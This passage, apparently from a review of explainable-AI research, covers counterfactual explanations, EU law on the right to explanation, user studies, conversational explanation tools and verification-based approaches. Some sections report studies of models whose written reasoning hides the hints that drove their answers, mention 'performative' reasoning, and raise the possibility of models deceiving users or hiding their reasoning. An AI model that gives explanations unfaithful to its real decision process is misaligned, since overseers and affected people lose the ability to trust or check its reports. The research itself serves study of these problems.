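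The causal objection is therefore serious when people use an explanation as advice about the future, but much weaker when they use it to contest a past decision. A company that offers advice should test whole plans, such as taking the course, not just changes to single inputs.

Advice can also go out of date. If the lender replaces its model while she pays off her debt, it may still refuse her after she meets the condition. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a company could commit by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated condition within a set period. This seems the fairest solution, though a lender would need exceptions for someone who pays off the debt and then loses her job.

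### Why the form suits people without technical knowledge

Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time. They argue that none of these requires an account of the model's internal workings. Even their law school network, tiny by modern standards, had 941 adjustable numbers. A student could still learn from one sentence about the exam score what would have changed the result.

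A LIME explanation is a simplified model that holds only near the original input, so its reader has to know how far from that input it can be trusted. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares such models to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers know those limits, but a lay person given an approximation as an explanation usually doesn't know its limits and may apply it where it is wrong. A counterfactual covers only the change it states, so its reader doesn't have to judge such limits.

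Counterfactuals help people contest a decision mainly by showing them which data to check. A company may hold tens of thousands of items of data about a person, and according to Wachter and colleagues, European law does not require it to tell someone who wants to correct errors which items most influenced a decision. If the applicant learns that one fewer late payment would have brought approval, and one of the two late payments was the bank's own mistake, she has grounds to contest the decision. If the lender tells her only about income, she may never check the late payments. Having several counterfactuals is therefore more important for people who want to contest a decision than for people who want to reapply.

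### What an affected person must be told in the EU

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no binding right to an explanation. They proposed counterfactuals as something companies could provide anyway. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled otherwise in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case in which a mobile operator refused a woman a €10 contract. It held that the GDPR gives people subject to such automated decisions "a genuine right to an explanation".

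The Court based this on the purpose of the right. People need to understand the reasons for a fully automated decision to effectively use their GDPR rights to express their view of it and contest it. The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step is acceptable, and the company must still provide an explanation if the system is complex.

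The word "actually" matters here because the information the company gave the woman suggested that her credit standing was very good, even though the operator had refused her based on the company's assessment. If the Austrian court confirms that the two results differed, the company has to explain why.

The judgment lets the Austrian court accept a counterfactual explanation as one way to comply, but does not require one. A single counterfactual might not be enough, since an applicant who hears only that the lender would have approved her with $10,000 less debt doesn't learn that it also used her income and late payments.

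The judgment also limits a company's power to withhold information. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The Court held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A lender could therefore no longer limit what an applicant learns simply by saying that disclosure would reveal its formula.

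### Whether people want these explanations

People ask contrastive questions, but they may not like the answers a system generates. In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues used a method from market research, showing people pairs of explanations for the same decision and asking which one a fictional customer would prefer. Each pair contained a counterfactual and a ranking of the inputs that mattered. The ranking was either one-sided, listing only inputs that favoured the decision, or two-sided, also listing those that counted against it. The explanations also varied in length and detail, so the researchers could estimate how much each characteristic contributed to people's choices.

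The first study had 216 participants, who judged explanations for targeted adverts and refused loans. The second had 960, and each saw either granted or refused applications for either a laptop loan or a mortgage. In the table, a higher score means the format was more popular, and each row adds up to about zero.

| Decision | Counterfactual | One-sided ranking | Two-sided ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
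| Targeted advert | −0.44 | 0.77 | −0.33 |
| Loan refused (first study) | 0.13 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Laptop loan granted | −0.92 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Mortgage granted | −1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Laptop loan refused | −0.15 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mortgage refused | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

By these estimates, a typical participant would choose the two-sided ranking over the counterfactual about 86% of the time when a laptop loan was granted, if the two were otherwise alike. After a refusal, no difference between the formats was statistically significant. Ramon and colleagues summarise this by saying that counterfactuals are unpopular unless they follow a negative outcome, though even then participants did not prefer them to the other formats.

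They attribute this to people preferring to hear about the good outcome, which a counterfactual describes only when the loan was refused. A counterfactual for a granted loan instead describes how it could have been refused. This counts against the proposal by Wachter and colleagues to give counterfactuals for favourable decisions as well. Participants also mostly preferred explanations with six inputs to those with three, which fits poorly with the idea that people want only one or two causes. But the rankings also differed from the counterfactuals in layout and wording, and participants were choosing for a fictional customer rather than receiving a refusal themselves.

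Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, tested a wider range of contrasts. They analysed responses from 698 members of the American public, each of whom read about one of six automated decisions:

- a refused loan
- a warning of heart disease
- a reassuring medical result
- a late arrival time from a driving app
- a welcome film recommendation
- an unwelcome film recommendation

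Each participant then ranked six explanations of the decision. One listed all the causes, and another was a counterfactual. Two were contrasts, one with someone who had the opposite outcome and one with the person's own past. The last two described a similar person with the same outcome, one in more detail than the other.

Overall, the complete explanation came first on every measure of value, including trust, usefulness and how well people felt they understood the decision. The counterfactual came second to last both for being understandable and for being detailed enough. But for the refused loan, the counterfactual and the contrast with an approved customer were the most popular. For the heart disease warning, the contrast with another person did about as well as the complete explanation, as did the contrast with the past for the late arrival.

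Some of the reasons people gave had little to do with clarity. Of the 77 who commented on comparisons, 13 disliked all comparisons and 14 disliked comparisons with other people, while 17 liked comparisons with a typical person or someone like themselves. A system that follows Miller's findings could still annoy many of its users.

The result weakens Miller's argument less than it seems to. Ahn and colleagues wrote the contrasts in advance, so many participants may have read an answer to a question they weren't asking. A complete explanation is more likely to cover whichever alternative a reader has in mind. The study's complete explanations were also fairly limited. The loan version fitted into one long sentence, but no sentence could list everything that affects a large neural network's output. The study is therefore better evidence that people want more than one cause than that they want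 the whole calculation.

Both studies measured what people liked, and neither tested whether an explanation helped anyone spot an error in their data, win an appeal or qualify for a loan, which are the benefits Wachter and colleagues claim for counterfactuals. Doctors and patients may also have different preferences from the general public. Still, both studies found that a counterfactual is no less welcome to a refused applicant than the main alternatives, and refused applicants have the most use for one.

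## The case for explanations in conversation

To give a contrastive explanation, a system has to guess which alternative the person has in mind, unless the person can tell it. Some researchers therefore argue that no fixed form of explanation can suit everyone, and that a system should explain in ordinary language and answer follow-up questions.

The refused applicant might ask why the lender turned her down, then why it approved her colleague. She might add that one of her late payments was the bank's mistake and ask what her score would have been without it. The loan officer could ask how the model treats everyone with high debts, and the engineer could ask for past cases like the applicant's. Each would get a suitable form of explanation without needing to know its name.

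Conversation also eases the conflict between brevity and completeness. If people can ask for more, the system can start with a short answer and add detail where they want it. But follow-up questions mainly help people get missing information, and if the first answer was false, the second may only elaborate on it.

### What practitioners wanted

*Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 26 people who already used explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Fourteen were doctors who also did research, and 12 were policy researchers studying financial decisions such as loan approvals. Eleven of the 26 understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood those of any other method.

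Twenty-five people disliked being unable to have a conversation about an explanation, and 24 disliked not knowing how accurate it was. Many imagined questioning a model as they would question a colleague about a diagnosis. Twenty-four did not want to learn commands, and 17 wanted the system to choose which explanation method to run.

The interviewees were describing a tool they hoped for, so the interviews can't show that it would help them. But they wanted to know how accurate an explanation is, which suggests that they wanted more than friendlier wording. Lakkaraju and colleagues included reliable statements of confidence among their five principles for interactive explanations. They also warned that a language model's freely composed answers can be wrong, and that scripted replies may be necessary where mistakes are unacceptable.

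### From a question to a query

Three of these researchers also helped build TalkToModel, which Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) present in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. It answers questions about models that classify rows of a table, such as loan applications. Suppose a user asks what would happen to applicants over 30 if each of them owed $10,000 less. In simplified form, the system turns this into three operations:

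```
filter(applicants, age, 30, greater than)
change(applicants, debt, 10000, decrease)
predict(applicants)
```

It does this as follows:

1. Before any conversation, it builds a small query language from the names and values in the lender's data. If the data don't include employment, no query can mention it.
2. It fills in templates to produce 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and queries, and uses them to train a language model to translate questions into queries.
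3. When the user types a question, the language model translates it. The software blocks anything that would make the query invalid.
4. The software runs the query on the lender's model.
5. It puts the results into a prewritten sentence that repeats the conditions, here an age over 30 and $10,000 less debt.

If the user then asks about "those people", the query looks up the last filter.

The language model interprets the question but doesn't write the answer, so it can't add invented facts, though it can still misinterpret the question. The best version translated 64% to 77% of the test questions exactly right, depending on the dataset. When the translation is wrong, the user may get a correct answer to a question she didn't ask, and she can notice this only if she reads the conditions. Current language models would probably make far fewer of these mistakes.

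When a user asks which inputs mattered most, TalkToModel runs several versions of LIME as well as KernelSHAP. It makes small random changes to the inputs that each method ranks highest, and keeps the ranking whose top inputs affect the prediction most. Users therefore don't have to choose between the methods, which many of the data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues didn't know how to do. But this test defines "mattered" as sensitivity to small changes, while Shapley values, which KernelSHAP estimates, divide up the prediction's difference from a reference.

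Slack and colleagues compared the system with a popular point-and-click dashboard. The participants were 45 health workers, nearly all without machine-learning training, and 13 people with at least graduate-level training in the field. Each participant used each tool to answer five questions about a diabetes model.

| Group and tool | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered |
|---|---|---|
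| Health workers, dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% |
| Health workers, TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group, dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% |
| Machine-learning group, TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% |

The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard. But only 54% of the machine-learning group thought they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, compared with 73% of the health workers. Some of the specialists preferred to look at the data themselves.

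The improvement was large for both groups, but the task was narrow. Participants looked up facts about the model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient, and didn't have to judge whether a prediction was wrong. Nearly half of the health workers' errors with the dashboard came on two questions about the most important inputs, which took several steps to answer. A better dashboard might have narrowed the gap.

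Later systems extend the design to explaining language models. In *KnowThyself*, Prasai, Du and colleagues describe an assistant that rewords a user's question, sends it to a suitable tool for studying a model's internals, and explains the resulting charts.

### A language model as teacher

TalkToModel relies on people knowing what to ask. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that the language model should take more initiative. Over several turns, it would infer what the user knows and use that to help them understand the model. It might remember that someone is unfamiliar with gravitational waves, or keep an explicit record of what they understand and what confuses them. Paris's TAILOR program needed someone to supply a list of what the reader knew, whereas a language model would infer this, possibly incorrectly.

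Kim and colleagues give hypothetical examples. One builds on research in which chess grandmasters learned new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. A version that could hold a conversation would detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then set puzzles slightly beyond what the player can solve alone. A player ready for a different idea would get different puzzles.

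They suggest testing such a teacher by whether its students can predict what the model will do in new cases. This is a much better test than asking people whether they feel they understand. It also takes a lot of work, because every conversation goes differently and a method that works for one person may fail for another.

Kim and colleagues concede that a conversation may miss important behaviour, especially if the model is trying to deceive the user, so they think inspecting the model's internals directly may be better when the stakes are high. They also accept that models often don't know why they perform well or badly. One remedy they propose is for researchers to question a model while altering its internals, and compare its account with what they changed.

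A conversation also doesn't produce a standard explanation that several people can examine together. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end. The refused applicant would need one if she went to court, and so would a regulator checking whether the lender gives similar applicants consistent reasons.

### Translations, justifications and reasoning

A language model's explanation may be a translation of another method's output, a justification written after the model's answer, or the reasoning it wrote before answering. All three can sound alike, but each is faithful under different conditions.

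| What the language model writes | What would make it faithful | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Translation of another method's output, such as a SHAP chart | The chart describes the model accurately, and the text keeps the chart's meaning without adding to it | Compare the text with the chart, and test the chart against the model |
| Justification written after the answer | The reasons it gives are the ones that decided the answer | Change those factors and see whether the answer changes as the justification implies |
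| Reasoning written before the answer | The answer depends on the written steps, and they omit nothing that decided it | Alter the steps, or plant an outside influence and see whether the reasoning mentions it |

In the SHAP chart for the refused applicant, her late payments have the largest negative number. "Your late payments lowered your score most" is a faithful translation, but "Your late payments show that you can't manage money" adds a claim found in neither the chart nor the lender's rule. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, warn that language models can over-interpret such outputs, omit parts of them or invent causes.

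They are more doubtful about justifications. In their view, a language model has no access to the process that produced its answer, and it writes the justification the same way it writes any other text. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer.

Reasoning written before the answer is more likely to be faithful, because the model can use it. But *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a study of "performative" reasoning, in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. It also cites research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. The steps of a hard calculation therefore probably deserve more trust than the reasons a model gives for an easy judgement.

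### Whether stated reasons match the real ones

Many tests of written reasoning plant a hint in the question and check whether the model follows the hint without mentioning it. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often do. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested newer models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the faithfulness rates in that study were as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without such reasoning, but the test used only hints that pushed the models toward agreeing with the user.

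A model's answer may reveal less than the reasoning behind it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports a keyword analysis in which 87.5% of reasoning texts mentioned the hint and 28.6% of answers did. Keywords are a crude measure, since a model can mention a hint only to dismiss it. Still, someone who read only the answers would have missed most of the mentions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that newer models fall for hints less often, which leaves these tests less to measure. They tested instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They proceeded like this:

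1. A language model answers a yes-or-no question about a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a real case from the same dataset that differs in at most two characteristics, such as age.
3. Five other language models predict what the first will answer about the new case, once without its explanation and once with it.
4. The researchers calculate how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieved:

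gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%.

Explanations from all 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, helped, with average gains of 11% to 37% across 7,000 pairs of cases. The result also held for reasoning written before the answer. The gain varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

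Explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer in about 15% of cases for the weakest model and about 7% for the leading ones. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

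Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations were more useful for prediction in every family tested, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is some evidence that models have some access to their own decision process. But the unrelated models' explanations achieved about nine-tenths of the same gain in prediction, so most of the benefit seems to come from a sensible account of the case, which another capable model can supply.

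The study gives good reason not to dismiss these explanations altogether. It is weaker evidence that they describe what the model computed, for the same reason that ProPublica's model could reproduce COMPAS scores without showing how COMPAS worked. The observers were language models, so people might gain less from the explanations. Mayne and colleagues note that an average gain may not be enough assurance where safety is critical, and that a model trying to hide its reasoning might behave differently.

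### Feeling that one understands

The experiment in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* measured how translations of XAI charts affect people. Its 128 participants, recruited online in August 2026, each saw seven charts, including SHAP and LIME charts and a heat map of a faulty circuit board. They saw each chart twice, once alone and once with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers randomised which version came first.

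After each chart, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5: "I understand how the model works" and one about trust in the model's prediction. With the explanations, the average rating rose from 3.61 to 3.96 for understanding and from 3.76 to 4.01 for trust. Ratings of understanding rose for all seven charts. The results were similar among the 75 participants who passed every attention check.

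The experiment did not test whether participants understood the charts better, since it didn't ask them what the charts meant or have them spot errors. The researchers acknowledge that the explanations may have created an illusion of understanding. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with the added text, a difference that was not statistically significant. They may have skimmed the text, or it may have saved them the work of deciphering the chart.

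The texts also went beyond translation, because the researchers' prompt asked for any relevant accuracy improvements. The text for the circuit board included a reported rise in inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% with such heat maps. That gives readers a good reason to trust the system even if they learn nothing about how to read the heat map. The credit card experiment by Xuan and colleagues is stronger evidence for conversation, because people who had practised with a chatbot did better on a test they took without it.

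### Fluency and the people who cannot check

The central objection is that fluent explanations persuade people who can't judge their content. In an example from Herrewijnen and colleagues, a person without medical training finds an explanation convincing because it uses technical terms, while a doctor sees that the reasoning is flawed. They also cite studies in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. People without expertise have the most to gain from explanations in plain language, but they are also the least able to tell when those explanations are false. With a confusing SHAP chart, they may at least realize that they haven't understood it.

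Herrewijnen and colleagues agree that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that an unfaithful explanation that reads fluently may be worse than none. In response, they mainly propose using language models to make faithful methods accessible, with restricted prompts, fixed output formats and a step that verifies the text. TalkToModel's prewritten sentences are a strict version of this. A lender could allow freer wording if its software checked each claim before the applicant saw it. For example, to check the claim that one fewer late payment would have led to approval, the software only has to run the model again with that change.

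They also suggest treating a model's justification as an argument for people to evaluate, whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer. A language model could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. This seems sensible for doctors, but it doesn't answer the objection for patients, who usually can't evaluate medical arguments.

The main reply also depends on having a faithful explanation method whose output can be translated. A lender can test claims about its scoring model, but current methods explain only a small part of how a large language model reaches an answer to an open question. Someone who asks such a model for advice may therefore do better to check the advice than to ask the model how it reached it.

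## The case for showing evidence instead of explaining the model

The refused applicant can check the entries in her credit file without knowing how the lender's model weighs them. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that it is often better to help people find out whether an output is right than to explain the model.

Some critics think thorough testing makes explanations unnecessary. Others would welcome good explanations but think the current ones give false reassurance. The most radical critics want researchers to stop explaining complex models to ordinary users.

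### Whether testing is enough

The argument for relying on tests comes from medicine. The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and that nobody is sure how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by choosing treatments based on mistaken theories. London concludes that a hospital should judge a model, like a drug, by how well it performs. Durán and Jongsma reach a similar conclusion using reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.

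In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) replies that a drug, unlike a diagnostic model, doesn't make decisions. A doctor who can't say how lithium works can still say why she prescribed it, for instance because it has helped patients with similar symptoms. But a model that makes diagnoses takes over part of her decision, and people expect reasons for decisions. The harmful treatments London describes even support this expectation, since they show that it matters whether someone decides for good reasons.

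Durán and Jongsma also argue that a tool for explaining a model needs its own explanation, which needs another, without end. Buijsman answers that most such tools are not black boxes, and that some of their results are plainly correct. A counterfactual, for example, correctly identifies a change that alters the output. The philosopher Scott Robbins argues that explanations are useful only to people who already know which reasons are good, and that those people could write the rules themselves without machine learning. But most of us can recognise a good driver, or a cat in a photograph, without being able to write down rules for either.

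These replies refute the claim that nobody needs explanations, but they don't show that explanations help. Buijsman allows that people may trust their doctors for their track record rather than their reasons, and that reliabilism may be correct. But even if a trial finds that a model is right about 90 patients in 100, the doctor still doesn't know whether it is right about the patient in front of her.

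Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that a hospital can demand both testing and explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, and their patients often differ from those a doctor sees. An explanation that shows that a model is medically implausible could save developers from running a trial.

### False reassurance about single patients

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods are unlikely to produce trust, transparency or protection against bias when a clinician has to decide about one patient. They recommend rigorous validation and caution against requiring explainability in models for clinical use. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour, but clinicians often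 can't tell whether the explanation of a single case makes sense, so they fall back on intuition.

If a heat map highlights a patch of a scan and the doctor sees a kidney there, she will probably assume that the model recognised the kidney, but it may have responded to something else in the same pixels. Even a good map may give the doctor no new information. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe radiologists who have found a lesion on a mammogram and must decide whether to take a biopsy. The map highlights the lesion they have already found. Babic and colleagues, in an article covered by Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, call the feeling that such explanations produce "ersatz understanding".

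Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to images, because a pixel has no meaning by itself. A patient's glucose level does have meaning, so a clinician who learns that it drove a prediction can consider whether that is sensible. This is a fair point, but clear inputs don't guarantee good judgement. The apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used familiar inputs, such as the number of bathrooms, yet people who could see the price formula were worse at correcting its most absurd price than people who couldn't.

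### Whether the whole programme is mistaken

Afroogh and colleagues go furthest in criticizing the practice of giving users post-hoc explanations of complex models. They argue that the field rests on two paradoxes, two conceptual confusions and five false assumptions. Their criticism doesn't cover interpretable models or debugging tools.

An explanation of a large network that is simple enough for users is incomplete or false, because a faithful one would be too complicated for them. People can also confuse explaining a model with explaining the world, as a trainee would by studying a lender's rule to learn why people repay. Afroogh and colleagues also cite research in which people trusted genuine explanations about as much as ones that contained no useful information.

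They propose that experts in the subject certify a system by testing its outputs against established knowledge and real results. Users would rely on the certificate, much as patients take paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works.

The warning about confusing the model with the world is sound, and the mistake is common. The paradox is weaker, partly because it follows from their definitions. They count a fully faithful account of a model as making the model interpretable, so they use "explanation" only for accounts that are unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. A short statement about a complex model can also be true and easy to check, as the counterfactual about one fewer late payment is. Certification would do little for the applicant, because knowing that the model is right about most borrowers wouldn't help her find out whether it used a false entry in her file.

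### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that when people must decide whether to accept a system's advice, an explanation improves their decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify that the advice is correct. They define improvement as complementary performance, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

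Some arithmetic shows why verification is so valuable. Suppose a person can always tell whether the system's answer is right, accepts it when it is, and otherwise solves the problem alone. Then

team accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

where a is the system's accuracy and h is the person's. In an example from Fok and Weld, the system is right only 10% of the time and the person 80%. Together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, so even a poor system helps a little. If both are right 80% of the time, they reach 96%. Someone who can't tell good answers from bad ones gains nothing from the second system, because the best policy is to follow whichever of the two is usually better. The formula assumes that people do as well on the problems the system gets wrong as on the others, which is optimistic, since hard cases are often hard for both.

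Fok and Weld then sorted 29 comparisons from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification:

| Did the explanation let people verify the answer? | Comparisons | Person and system together beat either alone |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 5 |
| No | 24 | 3, and in all 3 they also did so without the explanation |

Nearly all the explanations in the second row were attributions or highlighted text. The pattern is striking, but the two researchers sorted the explanations themselves, and it isn't always obvious whether people can use a given explanation to verify an answer. Someone who knows an experiment's result may be tempted to sort its explanation to fit.

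By this test, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. If a program cites a passage from a trusted encyclopedia to show that Einstein was born in Ulm, the user can verify the answer from the passage, even if the program found the answer some other way. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may be useful for debugging and audits. Their argument also doesn't cover the applicant who contests her refusal, because she needs to know what the lender actually did with her data.

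### A maze and a medical forecast

Suppose a program reports that a large maze has a solution. Without an explanation, a person can check this only by solving the maze. If the program draws its path, the person can follow the line and look for places where it crosses a wall, which takes far less work than finding a path.

Even here, a drawn path can only confirm that the maze can be solved. If the path crosses a wall, the program made a mistake, but another path might exist. Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. Drawing a path to one exit helps little. They expect drawing the shortest path to each exit to be enough, though a person would still have to trust that no shorter routes exist.

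Suppose a model predicts that a patient will be back in hospital within a month, and its explanation lists her age, poor kidney function and two earlier admissions. Her doctor can confirm that all three are in her record and knows that they raise the risk. But no explanation available today could verify the prediction, because two patients with identical records may have different outcomes.

An explanation can still expose a gross error, such as a diagnosis of lung cancer based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld argue that this seldom helps much, because models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible and are sometimes right for bad reasons. In the second case, a doctor who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer.

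Forecasts also complicate the idea of overreliance. If a model is right far more often than the doctor, following it is a good policy even when it turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge people by whether they follow the model when they can expect it to do better than they would. This standard is fairer to the doctor but harder to measure than agreement with wrong answers, which most studies count.

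Some medical questions are more like the maze. If a system reports a fracture and marks the place on the scan, a radiologist can look there and check. The patient can look too, but probably won't know what a fracture looks like. Verifying an answer requires knowing what a correct one looks like, which takes domain expertise and hardly any machine-learning expertise.

### What checking costs

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* by giving people mazes to solve. They suspected that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of accepting a wrong answer. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so people had little reason to check.

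Their five studies had 731 participants, recruited online. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. It was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. When it was wrong, its path went through a wall.

The first study, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze. On small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong suggestions about as often with a highlighted path as without one. On the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, people with the highlighted path accepted wrong suggestions less often and chose the right exit more often.

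The second study replaced the highlighted line with written directions, such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information but took much more effort to follow. People who read the directions relied on wrong suggestions more than people who saw the line did, and about as much as people who had no explanation.

In the third study, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but there were only 15 of them. People in the fourth study earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they relied less on wrong suggestions when the payment was higher. In the last study, people put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

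So overreliance isn't entirely fixed, and not every explanation makes it worse. But whenever the AI was wrong in these experiments, its explanation contained a visible mistake, an advantage that explanations rarely have in practice. An attribution for a wrong medical forecast, for example, may contain no mistake. The studies were also designed to require no special knowledge, so they can't show how much a specialist's training reduces the effort of checking.

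### Evidence for and against each option

Miller, whose survey of human explanation supports the case for contrastive answers, later argued in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that systems should often stop recommending answers. The paper asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. At a talk to more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster.

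Most explainable AI works like Bluster. Even a contrastive explanation takes the system's answer as given and argues for it against the alternatives. Miller calls the other approach evaluative AI, and illustrates it with a tool for diagnosing skin lesions:

1. The tool starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three most likely, without saying which it favours.
2. The doctor picks one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer.
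3. The tool lists the evidence for it: the lesion is on the back, has a typical colour and some scarring, and sometimes bleeds.
4. It also lists the evidence against it: the lesion is asymmetric and itchy, and has recently changed colour.
5. The doctor examines other diagnoses in the same way and then decides.

Showing evidence is meant to stop people from fixing on one answer. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who did best quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it.

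Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built and tested a version based on weights of evidence. The weight of a finding compares how common it is with and without a given diagnosis:

weight = log [ P(finding, if the diagnosis is right) / P(finding, if it is wrong) ]

If, hypothetically, 60% of carcinomas and 20% of other lesions bleed, bleeding has a weight of log(60/20), or log 3, which is positive and so counts in favour of carcinoma. A finding that is rarer in carcinomas than in other lesions has a negative weight. In the experiments, people made more accurate decisions with this evidence than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone, and they relied less on the system. They were also slightly more likely than people given recommendations to disagree with the system when it was right.

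This approach requires more from users than a recommendation does. They need enough domain expertise to think of plausible options, recognise what a finding means and weigh findings that conflict. Specialists do this every day, but a beginner may have no hypothesis to test and could be lost among seven lists of evidence, even if the tool removes the unlikely options. Users also need time, and Miller recommends the approach for infrequent, fairly high-stakes decisions for which a person is accountable. A loan officer with thirty applications a day might do better with recommendations.

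Miller admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. The show of hands for Prudence is only weak evidence that they won't. In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, making people think before they accepted a recommendation slightly reduced overreliance, but participants liked those designs least.

Calling this information "evidence" can also overstate its reliability. The doctor can see that the lesion bleeds, but the claim that bleeding favours carcinoma, and by how much, comes from a model. Someone still has to test that claim, so evaluative AI also needs the validation that Ghassemi and colleagues want.

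### Fluent reasons or a measure of confidence

A simpler alternative to explanation is to show how confident the model is in each possible answer. *The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared this with explanations written by a language model, first on visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel in a three-by-three grid of shapes.

In the first study, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after also seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, with the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

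Next, 100 people each solved ten puzzles with one kind of support, or none. Another 80 answered ten verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The AI was right on six of the ten in both sets. The table gives the main results. "Recovered" means that a person rejected a wrong answer and found the right one.

| Task | What people saw with the AI's answer | Followed correct answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
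|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

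On the puzzles, people seem to have recovered from errors more than twice as often with probabilities as with explanations. But each group had only 20 people, who each saw four wrong answers, so the comparison is between about 30 recoveries out of 80 with probabilities and about 13 out of 80 with explanations. Cohen and colleagues report highly significant differences in recovery across the conditions, but their test statistic is the same as the one for accuracy, which looks like a mistake. The gap may well be real, but confirming it would take a correct test and preferably more participants.

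A broader claim about fluent explanations would also have to account for the LSAT results, where people given the language model's explanations were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They did much better than people given experts' explanations. The improvement in accuracy is clear, but the LSAT statistic for recovery is again identical to the one for accuracy, so the recovery test needs correcting.

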